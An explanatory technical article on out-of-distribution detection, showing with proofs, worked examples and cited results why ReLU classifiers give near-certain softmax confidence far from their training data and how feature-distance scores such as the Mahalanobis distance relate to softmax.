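# Why softmax confidence fails far from training data while feature distances need not

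## Features, logits, confidence and what "far from the training data" means

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each new input, it returns one probability per class. The probabilities add up to one, and the list usually has no entry for "none of these", so a network trained on some kinds of tumour will label any other kind as one of those. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. OOD detection is the study of how to notice OOD inputs.

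A network can put nearly all its probability on one class even when the input is unlike anything in its training data, so checking for a low probability often fails to flag such inputs. The numbers the network computed one step before the probabilities may still lie far from those of every training example.

In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined 33 clinical samples of tumours that were missing from the training data of a hospital classifier, which reads chemical marks on DNA. The classifier gave 14 of the 33 a confidence above 0.9: 11 of the 27 measured on one type of array and 3 of the 6 measured on a newer one. An unusualness score computed from the internal numbers of a second network had a median above 0.82 for both array types, against 0.31 for the tumours in that network's training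 set. The researchers picked these samples because the hospital classifier had failed on them, so 14 in 33 is not a rate to expect in a clinic. The confidences and the internal numbers also came from different networks. The paper avoids this mismatch in a comparison within a single brain-tumour network, where unfamiliar tumours got high unusualness scores across a wide range of confidence values.

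This matters most where a system should abstain or call a person when an input is atypical. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) treat low confidence on such inputs as a minimal requirement for any classifier. A medical system could then ask a doctor to check the diagnosis, and a car could turn to other sensors. For tumours, Alom and colleagues list review by a specialist pathologist, further molecular tests or discussion at a tumour board. If the predicted probability is the only trigger for these steps, an atypical input that receives a probability of 0.95 will not trigger any of them.

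### From an image to a probability

An image enters the network as a list of pixel values, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network uses this function, or a close variant, throughout.

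After many such layers, just before its last linear layer, the network has turned the image into a vector $\varphi(x)$, often with hundreds of entries. This vector is called the *features*, and its Euclidean length is the *feature norm*.

The last linear layer turns the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*. For class $k$, with learned weights $w_k$ and a learned constant $b_k$,

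$$z_k = w_k \cdot \varphi(x) + b_k .$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

*Softmax confidence* is the largest of the $p_k$. Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and truck produces the logits 5, 2 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 156.8, so the confidence in "cat" is 0.946. Doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 0 raises it to 0.997, even though the order of the classes is the same and there is no new evidence. The confidence rises because doubling widens the gaps between the logits, and the exponential turns even modest gaps into near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace high-confidence mistakes to the exponential function's fast growth.

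Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the logits 0, −3 and −5 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall level, which can carry information. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares an image familiar to the network with an unfamiliar photograph of a house number. Their softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99. The paper's alternative score, the energy $-\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, changes when all the logits rise or fall together. It was −11.19 for the familiar image and −7.11 for the house number.

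The last layer, which computes the logits from the features, also loses information. With 500 features and ten classes, it maps 500 numbers to ten. A feature vector can move far in any direction at right angles to all ten weight vectors without changing the logits. An input can therefore have unusual features but ordinary logits.

OOD scores fall into two families, depending on where along this path they are computed. A *logit-based score*, such as softmax confidence, the maximum logit or the energy, uses only the logits. A *feature-based score* compares $\varphi(x)$ with the features of the training data, for instance through the Mahalanobis distance (the distance to a class mean, adjusted for the spread of the training features) or the nearest-neighbour distance (the distance to the $k$-th closest training feature vector). According to *CORE* (2026), the practical difference is that feature-based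 scores need statistics estimated from the training data, while logit-based scores need no training data once the network exists.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that an unsure prediction and an atypical feature vector are both only indirect signs that an input came from outside the training distribution. Softmax probabilities over the known classes must sum to one, so an input far from all of them can still receive a high top probability, while a normal input that sits between two classes receives a low one. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives both errors as reasons to prefer distances. However, distances can only help if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones.

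### Two meanings of "far"

Much of the dispute over softmax confidence comes from people using "far from the training data" for two different situations.

In the theorems, "far" means a distance that grows without limit. Multiplying every entry of an input $x$ by a positive number $\alpha$ gives the input $\alpha x$, and the inputs for all such $\alpha$ form a *ray*. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network's weights, its softmax confidence tends to one along almost every ray as $\alpha$ grows. Images scaled this way soon stop being valid inputs. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 4 when $\alpha$ is 8. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem "does not directly apply" to images because pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

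In the benchmarks, "far" means unfamiliar: the test images are a different kind of picture from the training images, but their pixel values are in the normal range. In the standard test, researchers train a network on one collection of images and then show it another. Typically, they train it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and use SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the unfamiliar data.

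Hein and colleagues ran experiments of both kinds on the same networks. In the first, they took images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest multiplier that raised the confidence to 99.9%. The median over 10,000 trials was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, so an input need not be extremely far away to get near-certain confidence. In the second, they gave the CIFAR-10 network the house numbers unscaled. Its mean confidence was 0.800, compared with 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 images. That is too high for pictures that belong to none of the ten classes, but a detector can still use the difference.

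A decent benchmark result is therefore compatible with the proof about rays, which does not establish how well confidence works on photographs. When Hein and colleagues forced the pixels of their scaled noise images back into the range from 0 to 1, ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to nearly all of them. High confidence of the kind the theorem describes can thus occur within the range of valid images, at least for noise. Whether it also occurs for natural images has to be measured.

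How far an input is from the training data also depends on the space in which distance is measured. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input can be close to other inputs in raw pixels but far from them in a network's learned representation. A ray is defined in input space, while feature-based scores measure distance in feature space. How distance in one space translates into distance in the other depends on the network.

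### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR@95

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Suppose a classifier processes 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, and the system accepts every image whose softmax confidence exceeds the threshold and flags the rest. With the threshold at 0.9, perhaps it accepts 80 familiar images and 20 unfamiliar ones. Flagging 20 of every 100 familiar images may give the staff more than they can handle, so the operator lowers the threshold until the system accepts 95 of them. It then also accepts 78 of the unfamiliar images.

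That last figure is the *FPR@95* (false positive rate at 95%), the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. Some papers reverse the definition and report the share of in-distribution inputs that the system rejects when its threshold rejects 95% of OOD inputs, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

The other standard measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Pairing each of the 100 familiar images with each of the 100 unfamiliar ones gives 10,000 pairs. If the unfamiliar image has the lower confidence in 8,500 of them, the AUROC is 85%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

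Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR@95 of 78.3% for softmax confidence when the CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers. The same detector can produce both figures because most familiar images get very high confidence, which puts them above the house number in most pairs. But a few get lower confidence, and a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepts most of the house numbers. Results for this pairing vary with the network and its training. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects three earlier results in which the AUROC of softmax confidence is between 89.9% and 91.8%.

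AUROC depends only on ranking, so a detector can do well even when every confidence is very high. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who established softmax confidence as the field's baseline score, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network used a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the theorem about ReLU networks does not strictly cover it. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%, but the AUROC was 90% because real digits tended to score higher still. The 91% would be badly misleading as a probability of being right, but comparing each input's confidence with the usual values for digits would still catch most of the noise.

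Both measures also leave out how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar ones raises 495 false alarms. At an FPR@95 of 78%, it catches 22 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, so only about 1 in 23 alarms would be correct.

A chest X-ray system shows how thresholds work in practice, and that confidence does not always fail. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, set their thresholds using only familiar chest images, at the lowest 5% of confidences and the highest 5% of Mahalanobis distances. When they gave the network an X-ray of a foot, its output was "no finding". The top probability was 0.541, below the threshold of 0.768, and the Mahalanobis distance was 71.65, above the threshold of 55.56, so either score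 alone would have flagged the image. Over 400 chest images and 400 limb images, confidence reached an AUROC of 96.4% and Mahalanobis distance 99.1%. Limbs are about as easy a test as a chest X-ray system could face, and the result does not carry over directly to softmax confidence because this network gives each finding a separate probability.

### An older form of the problem

The problem predates the current interest in deep networks. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed that a linear classifier divides space with a plane and assigns every point on a class's side to that class, however far the point is from any training example. In *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015), Rudd, Jain and colleagues added that when confidence depends on distance from the plane, inputs from unknown classes that lie far from all known data get a wrong label with high confidence.

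Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks. They found that thresholding softmax probabilities helped only somewhat, and argued for measuring distance from known data in a space the network has learned, not in pixels. Their own method used the logits for this. This is closely connected to the older work because the last layer of a deep network is itself a linear classifier whose inputs are the features. If the feature vector grows longer without changing direction, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion, apart from the fixed constants $b_k$, and softmax turns wider gaps into higher confidence.

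## Why the softmax confidence of a ReLU network tends to one

A network small enough to calculate by hand already shows why confidence tends to one along a ray. Its input is a single number $x$. The training examples of class A lie near $x = 1$ and those of class B near $x = -1$. The network computes two features, and each logit is four times one of them:

$$\varphi(x) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big), \qquad z_A = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad z_B = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

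| Input $x$ | Features | Logits (A, B) | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4, 0 | 0.982 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 12, 0 | 0.999994 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | 40, 0 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Negative inputs give the same confidences for class B. Confidence is lowest at 0, halfway between the classes, fairly high at 1, where there are training examples, and higher still at 10, where there are none. In 64-bit arithmetic, the confidence at 10 rounds to exactly 1.

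### The theorem and its proof

The theorem of Hein and colleagues extends this to ReLU classifiers with any number of inputs, layers and classes. Under a condition on the weights explained below, almost any input $x$ has a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1 .$$

The proof starts from the on/off behaviour of the ReLU. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices $W_1, W_2, W_3$ and constant vectors $b_1, b_2, b_3$. For a given input, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every hidden unit that passes its number on and a 0 for every unit that outputs zero. The logits are then

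$$z = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3 .$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the affine function $z = Vx + a$, where $V = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$ and $a$ is the sum of the terms without $x$. $V$ and $a$ stay the same until a unit switches on or off. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on/off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many *linear regions*, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

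These regions are convex because each hidden unit restricts a region by one linear inequality, and any set defined by linear inequalities is convex. The straight line between any two points of a region therefore stays inside it. The example network has two regions. The rows of $V$ are 4 and 0 for positive $x$, and 0 and −4 for negative $x$.

A convex region contains the segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves the region cannot return to it. The ray can therefore visit each region only once. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, call this last region an outer linear region.

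Inside that region, the logit of class $k$ at the input $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $l$ is

$$z_{k^*} - z_l = \alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_l).$$

The first term grows linearly with $\alpha$ and the second does not change. Whatever the constants are, class $k^*$ eventually takes the lead and keeps extending it. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{z_{k^*}}$ gives

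$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-(z_{k^*} - z_l)}} .$$

Every term in the sum tends to zero, so $p_{k^*}$ tends to one.

Once the ray has reached its last region, the gap between the confidence and one shrinks exponentially as $\alpha$ grows. Starting from $x = 1$ in the example, confidence reaches 99.9% at $\alpha = 1.73$ and 99.9999% at $\alpha = 3.45$.

In the outer region, the network predicts the class whose logit increases fastest. Training examples affect that slope only indirectly, through the network's fit to data elsewhere.

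### The condition and the exceptions

The theorem requires that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region. If two rows are identical, the corresponding logits change by the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant. If those two logits are the largest, the confidence converges to a value below one.

This happens in the example if we remove the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and give class B a constant logit of 2, while class A keeps $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The network still separates the classes, with a confidence of 0.881 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. For negative $x$, its only hidden unit is off, so both rows of $V$ are zero and the confidence in B stays at 0.881 however far $x$ is from zero. For positive $x$, the theorem's conclusion still holds. Scaling up the input can also change the predicted class. At $x = 0.25$ the network predicts B with a confidence of 0.731, and at ten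 times that input it predicts A with a confidence of 0.9997.

Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. They add that a region with identical rows would exempt only the points in that region, and that nobody knows how to enforce identical rows during training. Their case for assuming that the rows differ rests on plausibility, but it is strong. With hundreds of hidden units, it is very unlikely that all of them switch off along a ray, or that two rows agree exactly for some other reason.

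The qualifier in "almost any input" is needed because two classes can tie. Even when their rows differ, an input can satisfy $v_k \cdot x = v_l \cdot x$, and scaling it never separates the two classes. For each pair of classes in each region, such inputs lie on a flat sheet through the origin with zero volume. There are finitely many of these sheets, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution lands on one with probability zero. In the example, the only exception is $x = 0$, which stays at 0 when scaled.

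Confidence also tends to one for inputs close to a tie, but these inputs need a large multiplier because the gap between their two largest logits grows slowly. The theorem puts no upper limit on that multiplier, and only an experiment can show how large it is for a trained network.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. Practitioners usually choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. This also divides the slopes of the logits by $T$, but positive slopes stay positive, so the gaps between logits still grow without limit.

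With $T = 10$, the example network has a confidence of only 0.599 at $x = 1$, where its training examples lie. Its confidence is 0.982 at $x = 10$ and again 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at $x = 100$. The higher temperature lowers the network's confidence on familiar inputs, but the network still becomes overconfident, only ten times further out. Because the far input still gets higher confidence than the familiar ones, no confidence threshold can accept the familiar inputs and reject the far one.

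Hein and colleagues draw the same conclusion for classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, because confidence is high on these inputs. They also state that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. That follows for anything computed from the softmax probabilities of a single network, but it is too strong for the logits. In the example, the top logit is 40 at $x = 10$ and 4 near the training data, so a detector that flagged unusually large logits would catch the far input. The standard logit-based scores miss it because they treat a large logit as a sign of familiarity.

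Hein and colleagues also proved that a network of radial basis functions with a softmax output, whose units respond only near training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples. Softmax alone therefore does not cause the high confidence of ReLU networks there.

### How large the multiplier has to be

Hein and colleagues ran their scaled-noise experiment on a small convolutional network for the handwritten digits of MNIST and on three residual networks, one each for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained all four with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. For the last column below, they clipped the noise images after scaling, setting every pixel value above 1 back to 1.

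| Training data | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence | Share of clipped images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Scaling the input always produced high confidence eventually, as the theorem predicts. Networks trained to be unsure about noise also reached it, though most needed larger multipliers. For normally trained networks, the median multiplier varied almost twentyfold between datasets, which the theorem does not predict.

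The proof does not explain the results for clipped images in the last column. Clipping takes an image off its ray because bright pixels stop growing at 1 while darker ones keep growing. At a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a uniform noise image exceed 1 and are clipped to 1. At 28.1, the share is about 96%. The inputs were therefore mostly saturated images with scattered darker values. The networks' near-certainty on these images is a separate failure from the limit in the theorem, and it is evidence only about this unusual kind of image.

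### One extreme variable, and other measures of uncertainty

Scaling a whole image is artificial, but a single extreme value is ordinary in patient records. For example, a blood measurement recorded in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large while every other entry is normal. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the theorem to this case. The paper was motivated by an earlier study of medical records in which several uncertainty measures failed to detect unfamiliar groups of patients.

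Changing one variable also moves the input along a straight line, so the convexity argument works as before and the input ends in one outer region. There, the growth of each logit depends only on the column of $V$ for the variable that changes. Ulmer and Cinà proved that one class's probability tends to one if this column has no repeated entries and $V$ has no zero entries. Intuitively, different entries give the logits different slopes, so the logit with the largest slope outgrows the others.

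This condition is stricter than the one for scaling the whole input. A network's output can easily be independent of a variable in some region, and then even an absurd value of that variable does not change the output. For a classifier with two input variables, Ulmer and Cinà found a matrix with a zero entry at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in one outer region. They expect violations to be rare in general, but a toy problem with two variables is weak evidence for that, since real tables can have hundreds of variables, many of them irrelevant.

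Their second extension concerns methods that combine several networks. An ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by switching off random units in repeated runs. Ulmer and Cinà considered four ways of turning the results into an uncertainty score:

- the largest average probability;
- the class variance, which measures how much the networks' probabilities for each class differ;
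- the predictive entropy, which is high when the averaged probabilities are spread over many classes;
- the mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, and so isolates their disagreement.

They proved that all four converge to fixed values as one variable grows, provided that every network in the group meets the no-zero condition.

The theorem establishes that an ensemble's uncertainty stops changing with distance, but not the level at which it stops. Suppose two networks are each certain about an input far from the training data, but one chooses class A and the other class B. The averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is the maximum for two classes, and the input would be flagged. If both networks choose A, all four scores indicate complete certainty. The theorem therefore establishes less about ensembles than about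 single networks.

That level depends on how differently the networks behave away from the data. Ulmer and Cinà plotted the scores for a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. A single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. The pattern was weaker in an ensemble trained to make its members differ. An ensemble can catch some inputs that a single network misses, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that its members will disagree where they should.

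### Which networks the proof covers

The proof works only if every step between input and logits is piecewise affine. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) lists the components that qualify: fully connected, convolutional and residual layers; ReLU and leaky ReLU activations (leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero); and max and average pooling. Batch normalisation also qualifies, because after training it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers. The proof therefore covers most of the image classifiers of the 2010s.

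Transformers mostly use smooth activations. The best known are the GELU, $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Swish (also called SiLU), $t/(1+e^{-t})$. A network built from these has no linear regions, so the proof does not apply as it stands. Ulmer and Cinà left the GELU case open.

The conclusion also holds for GELU and Swish networks. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17, and Swish never by more than about 0.28. If a GELU network and a ReLU network have the same weights, their hidden values after the first layer therefore differ by at most a constant. Later layers can enlarge that difference, but only by factors fixed by the weights, so the logits of the two networks also differ by at most a constant, however large the input. If the ReLU network satisfies the theorem's condition, the gaps between its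 largest logit and the others grow without limit along a ray. A bounded difference cannot stop that growth, so the confidence of the GELU network tends to one on the same rays.

Similar results hold in regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that a ReLU network approaches an affine function along every ray, and noted that the same proof works for Swish and other activations that approach the ReLU for large inputs. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) showed that GELU and Swish scale like the ReLU for large inputs.

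Replacing the ReLU in the example network with GELU or Swish leaves every confidence in the table unchanged. All three activations satisfy $\phi(x) - \phi(-x) = x$, so the gap between the logits is still $4x$.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* against inferring a network's behaviour from a single unit. A GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other, but a network of such units can grow in both. The paper's network of 64 GELU units, trained to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, grew without limit on both sides, with 34 units growing to the right and 30 to the left. Of 15 such networks of various sizes, 14 grew on both sides. In the remaining one, every unit grew to the right, so the output levelled off on the left. This can evidently happen in practice with one input variable and few units. The modified example with a single feature is one-sided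 in the same way, which is why its confidence froze at 0.881.

Unlike ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the sigmoid level off on both sides: tanh stays between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid between 0 and 1. Networks that use these activations have bounded logits, so their softmax confidence cannot tend to one. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a tanh network tends to a constant along every ray. For networks with one input and one output, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that both tanh and sigmoid networks approach constants exponentially fast outside the training range.

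A confidence that stays below one can still be very high. Replacing the ReLU with tanh in the example gives a confidence of 0.998 at $x = 1$, which rises towards 0.9997 as $x$ grows. The far input therefore still gets slightly higher confidence than the training examples.

### Normalisation before the last layer

Many current networks, including most vision transformers, apply layer normalisation just before the last linear layer. This operation takes the $n$ entries of a vector, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

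$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{h_j - \mu}{\sigma} .$$

The squares of the new entries add up to $n$, so the feature vector has norm $\sqrt{n}$ whatever the input was. Most implementations then multiply each entry by one learned number and add another, which changes the maximum norm but keeps it finite.

Features of limited length can only produce logits of limited size. Without the learned adjustments, the gap between classes $k$ and $l$ can be at most

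$$\sqrt{n}\,\lVert w_k - w_l \rVert + |b_k - b_l| ,$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and the constant of the last layer. The confidence of such a network therefore cannot tend to one along a ray, and the theorem's conclusion fails. Rocha and colleagues accordingly restrict their own claim about unlimited growth to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

This bound does little to limit the confidence. With 768 features, a common number in vision transformers, $\sqrt{n}$ is 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes are a distance of 1 apart, the gap between their logits can reach 27.7, which allows a confidence within about 10⁻¹² of one.

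In the example network, layer normalisation stops confidence from rising with distance, but it also removes any information about distance from the confidence. For any positive $x$ the features are $(x, 0)$, with mean $x/2$ and standard deviation $x/2$, and layer normalisation turns them into $(1, -1)$. The logits are then 4 and −4, so the confidence is 0.9997 whether $x$ is 0.01, 1 or a million.

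In a plain stack of layers, a layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded even if it comes early, because everything after it is a continuous function of a bounded vector. A skip connection that carries values around the normalisation can let the logits grow without bound again, unless another normalisation follows.

A bound of this kind still allows large weights to produce very large outputs. Ziomek and colleagues studied how training affects this in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss. They proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output (averaged over random starting weights) below a limit set by the training data. Without normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. Consistent with this, the outputs of small ReLU networks fitted to one-dimensional curves continued in a straight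 line beyond the data without normalisation, but soon levelled off with it.

This result depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that some normalised networks can have weights that fit the training data as well as possible and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Their guarantee does not carry over directly to classifiers, which are usually trained with a cross-entropy loss. That loss keeps falling as the logit gaps grow on examples the network already classifies correctly, whereas squared error is smallest when the output equals a fixed target.

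Some transformers do not preserve even the direction of a far input. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses transformers that read a table of labelled examples and then classify new rows. Under an explicit assumption about far inputs, the features of all such rows converge to the same vector, so every row receives the same probabilities. The accuracy on those rows is then that of always predicting the same class. The confidence could be 0.5 or 0.99, depending on the last layer's weights and the shared vector.

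## How one Gaussian model yields both a softmax and a distance

Softmax probabilities are conditional on the input belonging to one of the classes, and they don't measure how plausible that assumption is. In the example network, the input 10 has the features (10, 0), far from the training features near (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the softmax depends only on how much better class A fits than class B. We can make this precise with a simple statistical model of the features, which yields both a softmax and a distance that differ by a term we can write down.

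### A Gaussian for each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took a trained classifier and modelled the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Each class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$. All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the features spread around their class mean in each direction. Estimating them requires only the training features and their labels, with no retraining:

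$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\varphi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\varphi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(\varphi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top .$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The Mahalanobis distance from an input to class $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = \big(\varphi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\varphi(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by its usual spread. If the features have a variance of 0.25 along one axis and 0.01 along another, a displacement of 1 along the first axis adds 4 to the distance, while the same displacement along the second adds 100. Lee and colleagues used the distance to the nearest class mean, $\min_c d_c(x)$, as their OOD score. A large value means the features are unusual for every class.

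### The term that cancels

Under this model, the density of the features within class $c$ is

$$p(\varphi \mid c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^m |\Sigma|}}\; e^{-d_c/2},$$

where $m$ is the number of features. Let $\pi_c$ be the prior, the share of inputs that belong to class $c$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class given the features:

$$p(c \mid \varphi) = \frac{\pi_c\, p(\varphi \mid c)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(\varphi \mid j)} .$$

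The factor in front of the exponential is the same for every class because the classes share $\Sigma$, so it cancels:

$$p(c \mid \varphi) = \frac{\pi_c\, e^{-d_c/2}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, e^{-d_j/2}} .$$

Multiplying out the distance gives three terms:

$$d_c = \varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi \;-\; 2\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c .$$

The term $\varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi$ is quadratic in the features and does not depend on the class. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels as well. This leaves

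$$p(c \mid \varphi) = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot\varphi + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot\varphi + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c ,$$

which is the last linear layer and softmax of an ordinary classifier. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and the logits would no longer be linear in the features.

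When all classes are equally common, the log-odds of two classes $a$ and $b$ are half the difference of their distances:

$$\log\frac{p(a \mid \varphi)}{p(b \mid \varphi)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_b - d_a).$$

Softmax confidence therefore reflects which mean is closer and by what margin, but not how far away both means are.

The example network fits this model exactly if the class means are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the variance is 0.25 along each axis, with no correlation. Multiplying the means by $\Sigma^{-1}$ then gives the weight vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are the network's own. The constants are equal for the two classes and make no difference. At $x = 3$ the features are (3, 0), and the distances are

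$$d_A = 4\,(2^2 + 0^2) = 16, \qquad d_B = 4\,(3^2 + 1^2) = 40 .$$

Half the difference is 12, the gap between the logits 12 and 0. The confidence in class A is 0.999994, although under the model only about 1 in 3,000 members of class A would have features that far from their mean.

This network cannot produce the feature vector (13, 10), since one of its two features is always zero, but another network with the same last layer could. The vector's distances are 976 and 1,000. Half the difference is again 12, so the vector gets the same confidence of 0.999994 at a distance 61 times as large.

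### How well the Gaussian model fits

Gaussian features with a shared covariance imply a softmax with linear logits, but the converse does not hold. If every class has a density of the form $h(\varphi)\,e^{w_c\cdot\varphi + b_c}$ (with equal priors), where $h$ is common to all classes, then $h$ cancels in Bayes' rule and the class probabilities are a softmax with linear logits for any $h$. The Gaussian model is the case where $h$ is proportional to $e^{-\varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi/2}$. A classifier can therefore have correct class probabilities while its features follow some other distribution. Lee and colleagues wrote only that trained features "might" be Gaussian.

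To check the model, they classified test images by the nearest class mean, using the Mahalanobis distance, and matched the accuracy of the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This result is little evidence that the distance itself is a good measure of unfamiliarity, because the choice of nearest mean depends only on differences between distances, and the quadratic term cancels out of those differences. Only detection experiments can test the distance as a measure of unfamiliarity.

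In those experiments, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 was used to detect images of house numbers while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Softmax confidence detected 32.5% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 54.5%. ODIN, an earlier method that combines softmax confidence with a high temperature and a small change to the input, detected 86.6%. Lee and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis detector's rate to 96.4% with two additions. They changed each image's pixels slightly to reduce its distance before measuring the distance again, and they combined distances from several layers of the network.

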